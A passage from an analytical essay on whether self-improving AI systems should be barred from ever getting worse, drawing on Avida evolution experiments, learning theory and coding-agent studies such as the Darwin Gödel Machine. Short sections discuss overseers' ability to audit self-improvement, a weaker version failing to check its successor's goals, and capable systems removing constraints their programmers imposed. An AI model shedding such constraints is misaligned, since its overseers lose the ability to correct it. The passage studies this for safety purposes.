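The argument also assumes that the version making the next change must be the one acting in the world. Developers can separate these roles by keeping the old version in service while an impaired one works on improvements in isolation. Zhang and colleagues ran all their agents in isolated environments with time limits and did not deploy them in real development work. If the isolation holds, this approach limits the harm from a loss without forbidding losses. The case for never allowing a loss is strongest for a system that must act continuously and has no spare version to take over.

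### A weaker version may be worse at checking goals

1. Each version must check that its successor will pursue the same goals.
2. A less capable version is worse at this.
3. If a successor with different goals takes charge, it will pass those goals on, and its greater capability will not correct the mistake.
4. So no version in charge should be less capable than its predecessor.

Turchin calls the old version the parent and the new one the child. The parent has to test the child's values as well as its abilities, and in effect has to solve AI safety again for every child. He suggests that a capable parent might find and correct a flaw in the safety theory that people gave it. A weaker parent would presumably be less likely to do so.

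How well a version can check its successor probably depends on the gap between them as well as on the checker's own ability. Suppose a system scoring 50 builds one scoring 46, which builds one scoring 55. The loss may make the first check easier, because a stronger version is checking a weaker one. The second check is harder, because the version at 46 must check one 9 points above it. Going straight from 50 to 55 would leave a gap of only 5 points.

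This gives the requirement some support, but monotonic improvement also permits a much larger gap, such as a jump from 50 to 90. Turchin notes that when a child is much more intelligent than its parent, its superiority is quick to demonstrate but the child is harder to control. Yampolskiy adds that as a system becomes smarter and more rational, it is likely to remove constraints its programmers imposed. More capable versions could then be less likely to keep their original goals, even if they are better at checking them.

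Limiting the size of each change would address the gap directly. Yampolskiy suspects that slightly modified code is easier to prove safe than completely new code, which is another reason to keep changes small. Developers could also have the strongest version they trust check each change, even when a different version is in charge, or they could keep the checking module unchanged. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* requires a proof before each rewrite. All of these options protect the check against a temporary loss elsewhere in the system. The argument therefore supports requiring a minimum checking ability and barring an impaired version from approving its own successor.

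### A score that never falls is easier to audit

1. Overseers need to notice when self-improvement goes wrong.
2. If the rules allow temporary losses, overseers cannot tell at the time whether a fall in the score is temporary or the start of a lasting decline.
3. If the rules forbid every loss, any fall is a violation, and overseers can stop the process at once.
4. So the rules should forbid every loss.

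This argument supports the full requirement most directly, because the benefit it describes comes from having no exceptions. A floor of 45 is also easy to check, but it gives overseers no reason to intervene when a system falls from 60 to 46. Under a rule that a system must recover within three changes, overseers could identify a lasting decline only after the third.

However, the argument works only if the score tracks the capability that matters. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs, while the model's accuracy on hidden tests stayed the same. An overseer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model was improving. If accuracy had fallen, the overseer might have missed that too.

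Measurement error also makes it hard to tell whether a system has lost ability. He estimates that repeated tests of an agent on SWE-bench could vary with a standard deviation of up to about 3.3 points. An unchanged system would then often appear to have got worse. If overseers ignored every one-point fall as noise, a system could lose 20 points over 20 changes without raising an alarm. They would catch this if they compared each version with a fixed floor as well as with its predecessor.

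The requirement makes a system's future only partly predictable. If the current version scores 60, the next must score at least 60, but it might score 61 or 200. An overseer who fears a sudden gain in dangerous abilities would learn little from that lower bound, and would instead need a limit on how much the score can rise at each step.

A good audit has to follow the process rather than just its result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends tracking an agent's performance and resource use over successive changes. Chen and colleagues want every version a system keeps to have an audited score on a fixed set of tasks. These scores can show that measured performance never fell during one run, but not that the same procedure would avoid losses in another. Testing the procedure requires repeating the whole run, and only 22% of the 90 studies that described their systems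 as recursively self-improving audited two or more reruns.

Overseers can get part of the benefit without forbidding losses. Zhang and colleagues keep a record of every code change and evaluation, so that people can trace a problem to its source and restore an earlier version. Someone must still decide whether to tolerate a loss, a decision that a ban would make unnecessary. An overseer might accept the ban if few improvements depend on a temporary loss, but if many of the largest ones do, the ban would rule them out.

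## When a better system can only be reached through a worse one

The main objection to requiring monotonic improvement is Yampolskiy's point about local maxima, that some better designs may be reachable only through a worse one.

Whether a design is a local maximum depends on which changes count as one step. Let N(A) be the set of designs that a single permitted change to A can produce. A is a local maximum if C(B) ≤ C(A) for every B in N(A), but some design outside N(A) scores higher. A system under the "never worse" rule may still escape by moving to a B with the same score and trying again from there. It is trapped only if every chain of permitted changes that leads to a higher score lowers the score at some point along the way.

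Suppose a coding agent keeps notes on past bugs in files. One possible change makes it write the notes in a more detailed format. Another replaces the routine that reads the notes with one that can parse only the new format. The agent's test scores are as follows.

| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Old format | 50 | 42 |
| New format | 45 | 60 |

With only the new format or only the new reader, the agent can't use its notes properly, but together they raise its score from 50 to 60. A rule that accepts one change at a time, and only if the score doesn't fall, keeps the agent at 50 permanently. Testing the changes separately wouldn't reveal the gain either. The new format alone lowers the score by 5 points and the new reader alone lowers it by 8, so anyone who added the two effects would expect a score of 37.

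Biologists call this kind of interaction epistasis. They call the dip between two local maxima a fitness valley, where fitness is an organism's expected rate of reproduction. *Game changing mutation* (2025) counts a dip as a fitness valley only if the second maximum is higher than the first and at least two mutations away, with no other maximum on the way. The agent's valley is the narrowest this definition allows, since it takes two changes to cross.

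### What it costs to allow bigger changes

If the rule permits pairs of changes, the agent can go from 50 to 60 in one step and is no longer trapped. But the right pair is hard to find. With 1,000 possible changes, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. At one minute per test, testing every single change takes about 17 hours, and testing every pair takes almost a year. Groups of three would take about 316 years. Larger groups let the agent skip a longer series of worse systems, but each extra change in the group multiplies the number of tests by several hundred.

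Accepting a temporary loss avoids this long search only if the agent knows which of the many harmful changes to adopt. If it knew to adopt the new format, it would fall to 45 and then need at most 999 more tests to find the new reader. If it instead picks changes at random and tries every possible second change after each one, it will need about 333,000 tests on average, compared with about 250,000 for testing the pairs in random order.

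Accepting losses does save work if the size of a loss helps show which changes are worth building on. For example, most harmful changes might cripple the agent, while only 20, including the new format, lower its score by fewer than ten points. Building on just those 20 would take fewer than 20,000 tests. But the incumbent could use the same information to decide which pairs to build and test, so the saving doesn't require putting a weaker version in charge.

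### Harmful steps in digital evolution

To find out whether a real search has crossed a valley, researchers need a record of every step that led to the result and a way to undo individual steps. Both are possible with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processor time.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) evolved such programs with software called Avida. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying errors changed, added or removed instructions at random. A program that evolved the ability to compute one of nine logic functions received extra processor time, so it reproduced faster. The easiest functions doubled a program's share of processor time, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of bits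 and marks the positions where they agree.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues examined one of the 23 step by step, counting a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

Most of the 18 harmful steps are weak evidence that a decline was needed. Fifteen of them reduced fitness by less than 3% each, and may have survived only because a helpful mutation soon appeared in the same program. But step 110 destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND, one of the easiest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers took the first program that could compute EQU and undid the mutation from step 110, the program lost EQU. The next mutation therefore needed the harmful one to produce EQU, just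 as the new reader needs the new format to help the coding agent.

The rewards give a rough idea of the size of this valley. Losing NAND halved the program's share of processor time. The next mutation brought a 32-fold reward but also destroyed AND, which had been worth a factor of 4. On the rewards alone, the program fell to half its starting level and rose one step later to four times its starting level.

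In five of the 23 populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those, EQU depended on it. These counts leave out any dependence on earlier losses, but they suggest that most of the populations didn't have to cross a fitness valley just before reaching EQU.

In 20 of the 23 populations in the same experiment, the mutation that produced EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. A gate that required every existing function to survive would have rejected these mutations, even though each one raised overall fitness and would have passed a gate that compared total scores.

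The choice of measure also affects how hard the search is. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and none evolved it. When they left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded, 124 of 360 populations evolved it. So a developer can sometimes avoid traps by rewarding partial progress, without allowing any loss.

### Blocking every harmful mutation

Undoing a mutation shows that one route needed it, but another route might have led to the same result. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested this possibility in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* by preventing harmful mutations from the start and comparing the results with ordinary evolution.

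Covert's doctoral thesis, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), describes the method in detail. Avida ran each new mutant on a separate virtual processor and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutant was worse, the software either undid the mutation or replaced it with another, trying up to 100 times to find an acceptable one. Undoing mutations reduces the supply of new variants, while replacing them makes the remaining kinds of mutation more common, including lethal ones. Covert used both methods so that a side effect of one would be less likely to explain the result. He also allowed only one mutation per birth, so no lineage could jump across a fitness valley by getting two mutations at once.

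Each group had 50 populations, and each population evolved for about 45,000 generations. Covert then compared the fitness of the most common program in each population at the end. The median was significantly higher for the unrestricted populations than for any of the five groups in which he had blocked harmful mutations. Two of those five groups allowed fitness losses of up to 1%, but they did no better than the other three.

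One case in the thesis shows how an improvement can get in the way of a later one. A mutation that made copying slightly faster was so successful that more than 10,000 programs carried it at some point. But it also made EQU very hard, perhaps impossible, to evolve. The lineage that did evolve EQU lost the faster copying beforehand, and that loss counted as a harmful step.

Losses that mattered in this way were rare. In a later account of the 2013 paper, Covert reports that 36 harmful mutations in the 50 unrestricted populations later became beneficial and opened the way to further gains. Only 11 were necessary for their populations to keep evolving. He argues that those 11 nevertheless changed the outcome, because evolution can stall for very long periods without such events.

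According to the summary published with the paper's data, a much higher or much lower mutation rate reduced or removed the benefit. Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers (2006), in *From Bad to Good*, found a similar pattern in simulated RNA molecules, at least over a moderate range of mutation rates. Initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as initially helpful ones, without holding back progress. Some of the harmful mutations became advantageous while they were still spreading through the population.

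These experiments are good evidence that a blind search which changes one instruction at a time does worse when it must reject every change that lowers performance. They are weaker evidence about a self-improving AI, which can rewrite a whole module at once and partly predict the effect.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

A search can also get stuck because its score is misleading. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011) studied this in *Abandoning Objectives*, using simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm produced new networks by varying old ones. One version of the algorithm favoured robots that finished close to the goal. Another ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished far from where others had.

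In the harder maze, a dead end lay close to the goal, and the real route first led away from the goal. Searching for novelty solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, while searching for closeness to the goal solved it in 3. When robots are scored on closeness, one in the dead end scores well, and any small change that sends it back towards the real route lowers its score. Novelty search gives robots little reward for finishing in the dead end once several have done so.

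But the robots that left the dead end had never been able to solve the maze, so they didn't lose that ability by leaving. C falls along the route to success if it measures closeness to the goal, but not if it is 1 for a robot that reaches the goal and 0 for any other. The experiment is therefore a better argument against relying on a misleading score than against forbidding losses of real capability.

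Novelty also works well here because a robot can finish in only a limited number of places. A program can behave in endlessly many new and useless ways, so someone still has to decide which kinds of novelty are worth pursuing.

### Learners that must abandon a correct answer

Evolution experiments can't prove that a loss was unavoidable, because nobody can check every other route. Formal learning theory has produced such proofs for U-shaped learning, in which a learner gets something right, then gets it wrong, then gets it right again. Children sometimes do this with irregular verbs, saying "spoke" at first, then "speaked" after picking up the regular ending, and eventually "spoke" again.

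Carlucci and Case (2013) ask whether some tasks require this pattern in *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*. They use a model of language learning that E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s, in which a language is a set of sentences. The learner is an algorithm that receives all the sentences one by one, in any order and possibly with repeats, but never sees an example labelled as wrong. After each sentence it outputs a grammar, a program meant to generate exactly the sentences of the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its grammars are correct. The learner need not know when it has reached that point.

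In this model, a learner can trivially learn any single language by ignoring the data and always outputting the same correct grammar, so it is more useful to ask whether one learner can learn every language in a large class. U-shapes are necessary for a class if some learner can learn all of it, but every such learner abandons a correct grammar and later returns to one on at least one of the languages.

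To connect this with monotonic improvement, let C be 1 when the current grammar is correct and 0 when it isn't. A learner without U-shapes then satisfies C(Aₙ₊₁) ≥ C(Aₙ) on every language it learns. It can still replace one correct grammar with another, because C stays at 1.

Whether U-shapes are ever necessary depends on what counts as success.

| What the learner may output in the end | Name of the criterion | Are U-shapes necessary for some classes? |
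|---|---|---|
| One correct grammar, repeated for ever | Explanatory | No |
| Correct grammars from a finite set of two or more | Vacillatory | Yes |
| Any number of different correct grammars | Behaviourally correct | Yes |

The result for explanatory learning comes from *When Unlearning Helps* (2008), by Ganesh Baliga, John Case and colleagues. They also proved that a stricter rule, decisiveness, does reduce what such a learner can learn. *Maps for Learning Indexable Classes* (2020) defines decisiveness as never returning to an abandoned hypothesis, where two grammars for the same language count as the same hypothesis. The rule covers wrong hypotheses as well as right ones. A learner that settles on one grammar therefore never needs to give up a correct answer, but for some classes it must be free to return to an answer it has given up.

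The proof for vacillatory learning is short enough to give in outline. Suppose a learner M never has a U-shape and ends up using only finitely many correct grammars. Build a second learner, N, that watches M and always outputs whichever grammar M introduced most recently. For example, suppose M outputs

a, b, c, b, d, c, b, c, b, ...

and alternates between c and b from then on. N outputs a, b, c, c, d and then d for ever, because M introduces no new grammar after d.

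N has now settled on one grammar, but we still need to show that this grammar is correct. M uses c forever, so c is correct. If d were wrong, M would have gone from a correct grammar (c) to a wrong one (d) and back to c. This U-shape would contradict the assumption, so d is also correct, and N has learned the language with a single final grammar. The same argument works for any finite number of final grammars.

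A learner without U-shapes therefore gains nothing from being allowed several final grammars, since any class it learns can also be learned with one. But Case had already proved in *The Power of Vacillation in Language Learning* (1999) that some classes can be learned with two final grammars and not with one, so any learner that succeeds on those classes must have a U-shape.

Case describes a stronger theorem in *Theory of U-Shaped Learning*. There is a class that one machine can learn with at most three final grammars, but that no machine can learn without U-shapes, however many final grammars it uses. Carlucci and Case find the same pattern when they limit the learner's memory. Except in the simplest settings, forbidding U-shapes makes some otherwise learnable classes unlearnable.

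To succeed on every language in the class, a learner must sometimes abandon a correct grammar, because it can't tell that the grammar is correct. New sentences may fit another grammar better, and a learner that didn't switch would fail on the languages for which that other grammar is right.

The theorems don't predict how often U-shapes occur. A learner may avoid them on most languages in the class and need one only on an unusual language, or when the sentences come in an unusual order. The theorems also treat every wrong grammar as equally bad, whereas a real system could move from a correct grammar to an almost correct one and lose very little.

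### Level paths around the valley

A valley blocks improvement only if every route to the better system passes through it. Suppose the coding agent can also install a reader that handles both formats. Installing it leaves the score at 50, and switching to the new format then doesn't change the score. Replacing that reader with the one for the new format raises the score to 60. The agent reaches the better design in three single changes without its score ever falling. Programmers often change file formats this way so that the software keeps working throughout.

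The more kinds of change a system can make, the more likely it is to find a route to the better system that never lowers its score. If each of 1,000 possible changes had an independent 0.5% chance of keeping the score the same or raising it, the chance that none did would be 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With only 100 possible changes, it would be about 61%. This calculation probably overstates how easy such a route is to find, because the chances are unlikely to be independent and a change that keeps the score the same may lead nowhere useful.

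Covert's thesis contains some evidence for level paths. In each of the five groups without harmful mutations, at least one population became as fit as the best unrestricted population. So there were routes without any harmful step, even for the groups that allowed no loss at all. But the median fitness in every group was lower than in the unrestricted populations, so most populations had more trouble finding such a route in the time available.

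These routes can also depend on steps that neither help nor harm. When Covert blocked neutral mutations as well as harmful ones, the programs hardly adapted, and their fitness was far lower than when he blocked only neutral mutations. This counts against requiring every step to be strictly better, because that rule forbids neutral steps and so closes most of these routes.

### Foresight

An engineer who needs a new format and a new reader sees that they belong together and makes both at once, without testing half a million pairs of changes. If a designer can predict the combined result, a permitted change can be as large as the plan requires, and many local maxima disappear.

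Yampolskiy describes two ways a system might discover improvements. It could search all programs up to a certain length for one that is provably better, which would find the best program but is not feasible in practice. Or it could have enough scientific competence to engineer and test its own replacement. The digital organisms had no such competence, so their need for harmful steps may not apply to a system that has it. However, Yampolskiy considers it an open problem whether a system can intentionally invent something more capable than itself.

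Even a good designer can foresee only some interactions. It may be obvious that a file format and its reader belong together, but much less obvious how a new training method will interact with a new way of storing memories. To find out, the designer has to build the combination and measure it. If the first attempt scores 47, lower than the current system, she must again decide whether to abandon the idea or keep working on it.

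*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve this kind of judgement in self-editing agents. Before an agent edits its code, it can compare several of its own attempts, or compare a failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. The paper proves that these comparisons make a correct repair more likely.

The proof can't show that foresight gets a system out of traps, because its model contains no traps. The model represents an agent as a list of parts, each either right or wrong, and the agent solves a task if all the parts the task needs are right. Repairing a part therefore never makes the agent fail a task it could already solve. If a task needs two parts and both are wrong, repairing one leaves the score unchanged and repairing the other then raises it. In the coding agent's case, by contrast, the new format is part of the best design but does harm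 until the new reader is in place.

### Keeping the weaker version out of charge

The incumbent can also cross a valley without being replaced by anything worse. It copies itself and gives the copy the new format, and the copy scores 45. The incumbent keeps the copy, adds the new reader to it, and tests it again. The copy now scores 60, so the gate accepts it. The versions in charge scored 50 and then 60. The version that scored 45 breaks the requirement only on the build reading, which also covers versions that never take charge.

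The harmful step in Lenski's case study was somewhat like this. Only two programs ever carried the genotype that had lost NAND. The rest of the population kept its abilities and would have gone on reproducing if those two had died out. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive similarly lets development continue from an agent that scored lower than its parent.

This seems to be the best answer to the objection for most designs. The main remaining drawback is the extra work of running and testing the copy while the old version stays in use. Similarly, someone who types with two fingers can give up her evenings to learn touch-typing and keep using two fingers at work until the new method is faster.

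The method fails if the weaker version can improve only by controlling the real system. An AI that manages a power grid may need months of real operation to learn a new control method, because no simulation reproduces how the grid and its users respond. It will perform worse than the old version until it has that experience, which it can't get in a test environment. A short trial on a small part of the grid would limit the damage, but that part would still have a less capable controller during the trial.

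It also fails if the gate can't recognise a better version. The theorems about U-shaped learning apply to every algorithm, including one that considers new grammars privately and keeps outputting the old one until it has a reason to switch. Such a learner still can't avoid U-shapes on the classes that require them, because it can't be certain which grammar is correct after any finite number of sentences. With a reliable test of correctness, it could keep the first grammar that passed.

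## What self-editing coding agents show

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Since the agent is partly code, it can edit itself, and unlike a digital organism, it can plan its changes. Researchers have recorded the scores of many agents and their descendants, so we can check whether the agents got worse before they got better, and whether they had to.

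### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The original Gödel machine is a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change helps. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their starting agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a little code that gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Only the code around the model changes.

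1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks, and the system discards it if it can no longer edit code.
5. A child that passes attempts 50 more tasks and enters the archive whatever its score. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% and ranks among the top two attempts another 140.

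The chance of drawing a particular parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. With no children, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5 and one that solves 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so the stronger agent is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the stronger agent has nine children, its weight drops to 0.05 and the two are almost equally likely. No working agent is ever too weak to be chosen.

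After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were ordinary software improvements. For example, the first agent could only view or overwrite whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a single passage.

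The Darwin Gödel Machine deletes no working agent, so the best score in its archive can never fall. It therefore satisfies the best-kept reading of the requirement, but it violates the build reading whenever a child scores below its parent. The in-charge reading is harder to apply because the system splits the incumbent's job between agents. A weak agent may make the next change, while people can use a different one for real work.

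### The two dips

Scores fell twice along the best agent's line of descent in the SWE-bench run, at iterations 4 and 56. Zhang and colleagues present these drops as showing an advantage of exploring from many agents instead of only the best one. The drops are evidence against requiring monotonic improvement only if they were real and the later gains depended on them.

An agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/60), or about 6.3 percentage points. This somewhat overstates the noise when a parent and child attempt the same 60 tasks, because neither can get an easier set. He's estimate, that repeated tests of one agent vary with a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, is a better guide. At 3.3 points, the difference between two such tests has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so a child that is really 3 points better than its parent would score lower about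 a quarter of the time. A drop would have to exceed about 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

Some agents also faced different tasks. The first 60 come from two software projects, Django and Sphinx, while the extra 140 come from Django and Astropy. A parent tested on all 200 might score higher than a child tested on 60 simply because the Astropy tasks suited it.

Even a real drop in an agent's score may have contributed nothing to later gains. Suppose an agent adds a confusing tool that lowers its score by 5 points, and its child adds a retry feature that raises the score by 10. Removing the tool from the final agent would improve it further. We can't tell from the ancestry alone whether a loss was necessary or was a mistake that later changes outweighed. To find out, we would have to undo the change that caused the loss and test the final agent again, as Lenski and colleagues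 did with the mutation that preceded EQU.

### Which agent makes the next change

Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the system. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Who edits whom | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Any agent in the archive edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent edits all the others | 39.0% | 28.0% |
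| The newest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent so far edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version that keeps only the newest working agent made almost no progress. It replaced each agent with its child even when the child scored lower, and it kept no older copy to return to. The result is evidence for keeping old versions. Because this version was free to get worse, the result doesn't show that a system needs that freedom, and it doesn't test a gate that rejects losses.

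The version in the last row, which Zhang and colleagues call DGM Greedy, comes much closer to such a gate. A child that scores below the best agent so far never edits anything, so the measured score of the agent making the changes cannot fall. DGM Greedy achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain on each benchmark: 19.7 of 30 points on SWE-bench and 16 of 24 on Polyglot.

The missing third could result from never building on a weaker agent, but there are other explanations. The gap on Polyglot is only 4 tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so 30% would be a very poor result for that system. But Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread for the greedy version, which may have had a bad run.

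The greedy version also reduces variety by concentrating on one agent. An archive could keep many lineages and still reject every child that scores below its parent. If that system did as well as the full one, the greedy version's problem would be its lack of variety rather than its rejection of lower-scoring children.

Luck in testing can also slow a greedy search. If an agent that solves 35% of tasks on average scores 42% by luck, the search keeps editing that agent and rejects a child that solves 38% on average and scores 38%. A more accurate test would reduce this problem without making the search accept worse agents.

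A second comparison found a smaller gap. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Maxime Robeyns and colleagues, also has its best agent make the next change, according to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) ran SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting agent, with newer models and a limit of 800 task attempts. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, SICA rose from 40.0% to 50.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On Polyglot, they started at 20.3% and reached 25.4% and 27.1%, a difference of about one task. SICA reached its SWE-bench score even though it broke down after 360 attempts, when its inputs became too long for the model.

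In these experiments, the systems that always built on the best agent gained about a quarter to a third less than the Darwin Gödel Machine, although SICA fell short by only one or two tasks on each benchmark. The experiments don't isolate the effect of rejecting losses in performance, because SICA and the greedy version both differ from the full system in other ways.

### Do better agents have better descendants?

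A gate that compares scores is most useful if the higher-scoring agent is also the better starting point for further changes. Wang and colleagues checked this on finished runs by measuring the correlation between each agent's score and the best score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation, and 0 would mean none.

| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
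|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Pooled score of descendants, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 |

These correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. An agent's own score accounts for only about 8% to 20% (the squared correlation) of the variation in its best descendant's score, so a gate that accepts only higher scorers will sometimes reject the ancestor of a much better agent.

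The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built in response, chooses parents by pooling the tasks passed and failed by each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 24 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 18 each, while agent B solves 21 and its children solve 27 and 30. A's family solves 60 of 180, or 33%, and B's solves 78 of 180, or 43%. The system is more likely to build on B, even though A itself scores higher than B. The choice is partly random, so that a family with few results still has a chance of being chosen.

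To make the test in the last row fair, Wang and colleagues left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant. The pooled score still did better, though the size of its advantage on SWE-bench depends on the weighting. Without weighting, the SWE-bench correlations are 0.512 for the pooled score, 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

An agent's own score is only weakly related to that of its best descendant, partly because of how Wang and colleagues define success. Every agent in a run descends from the starting agent, so the starting agent always gets the highest possible mark for its descendants, even if its own score is poor. The winner's early ancestors share that mark, while a strong agent created near the end has little time to produce descendants. Noise in the scores weakens the correlation further. The finding by He that higher-scoring parents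 tend to have higher-scoring children is compatible with this, because it concerns the next generation, while Wang and colleagues look at the best descendant in any later generation.

Wang and colleagues also define an ideal version of their measure, clade-metaproductivity. (A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants.) For an agent a, it is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over every a′ in the clade of a when the search ends,

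where U is the share of tasks an agent solves and E is the average over the ways the search might go. This assumes that the search picks its final agent by U. They prove that a system which knew the exact value of this measure could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

The proof assumes that reward depends only on the final agent's score, so a temporary drop in performance carries no penalty. This assumption is reasonable for a search in a test environment, but not for an agent that does real work while it improves. A rule based on clade-metaproductivity also requires monotonic improvement, but its C measures what an agent is likely to lead to instead of what it can do now. Such a rule allows task scores to fall as long as expected final performance does not.

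### Agents that also edit their way of improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on human-written instructions to work out what to change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that process too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself.

They tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and on designing reward functions for training simulated robots. In one variant, each new hyperagent automatically replaced its predecessor as the parent of the next one. The figures are medians over five runs on tasks not used in the search, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

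| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| With an archive | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Each new version replaces the last | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

The variant without an archive did significantly worse on both tasks. Like its counterpart in the earlier system, it accepts every change, even a bad one, which shows the danger of being unable to return to an earlier version. This result is better evidence than the single SWE-bench run because it covers two quite different tasks, with five repeats of each condition.

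The zeros may overstate the losses. The starting hyperagent scored 0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and some of the improvement came from fixing this. A later edit that broke the format would bring the score back to 0 without affecting the agent's judgement of papers. An agent that failed a small first test on either of the two tasks also received 0 for all the remaining training tasks on both.

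Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then measured the ability to improve separately from task performance. They kept a meta agent unchanged, let it produce up to 50 new task agents for grading mathematics solutions, and recorded how much the best one outperformed the first. The starting meta agent had a median gain of 0.

They repeated the test with agents from two earlier sets of runs on paper review and robot rewards, one using hyperagents and the other using the Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions people had adapted to each task. The two systems' best task scores did not differ significantly (0.710 against 0.590 on paper review, and 0.372 against 0.348 on robot rewards). But the hyperagents produced large gains on the new task, while the agents from the other system produced almost none. A gate based only on scores from the first two tasks could have rated the two kinds of agent as nearly equal,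 and would have missed a large difference in their ability to improve.

### Other uses for weaker versions

A weaker version can help without becoming a parent. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, which builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent can study another agent's attempt at a task, and that other agent may have solved the task despite being weaker overall. In a test by Liu and colleagues on about 60 Polyglot tasks, the full system raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, but it reached 74.6% without comparisons between agents. An archive of rejected versions could therefore be useful even to a system whose gate never lets one of them become the current version.

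The 74.6% also shows how uncertain these scores are. It came from keeping one of the two kinds of comparison that Liu and colleagues added, yet the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither, reached 77.9%. One kind alone is unlikely to do harm when both together help so much. The difference between the two scores is about two tasks.

Another successor, SIFT (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026, *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*), sometimes builds on a child before testing whether it is worse. It uses a language model to compare a new agent's code with that of up to ten strong earlier agents, without giving the model any tasks or results. SIFT combines these comparisons with test scores to choose parents, and an agent still waiting for its test temporarily takes its parent's score. A child that has lost ability can therefore make the next change while it still has its parent's score.

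In one run, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 30 steps, compared with 30.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine after 80. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. Building on untested children evidently didn't prevent progress when the search could abandon a bad branch later. But SIFT used newer models for editing and judging, so the comparison doesn't show that its way of choosing parents was better.

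Fu and colleagues also criticise the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing agents on randomly drawn tasks, since an agent may score well only because it drew easy ones. SIFT uses the same 50 tasks for every agent it tests in full, which makes it easier to compare an agent with its parent. A gate that rejects changes that lower the score would also need to test both agents on the same tasks.

### What the experiments leave open

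The underlying language model was frozen in all these experiments, so restoring the old code brought back everything an agent had lost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents might rewrite their own training code. Losses would then be harder to reverse, because recovery would require saved weights as well as saved code. But a new training method might also perform poorly for longer before it led to improvement, so a ban on losses would do more harm than it did here.

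The tasks are narrow, and some gains depend heavily on the model. The Polyglot run used o3-mini to solve the exercises. When Zhang and colleagues switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the final agent scored 33.3% and the starting agent 32.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they scored 36.8% and 35.6%. Each gain is about three exercises out of 225. The SWE-bench agent kept much more of its advantage, scoring 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet against 19.0% for the starting agent. Similarly, a score could fall because the new code works badly with one model, even if the agent has not become less capable in general.

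Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another either. Liu and colleagues found that the Huxley-Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent scored 13.3% on a selection of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, while the starting agent scored 16.7%. If the selection had 60 tasks, like their main test sets, the difference is two tasks and could easily be chance.

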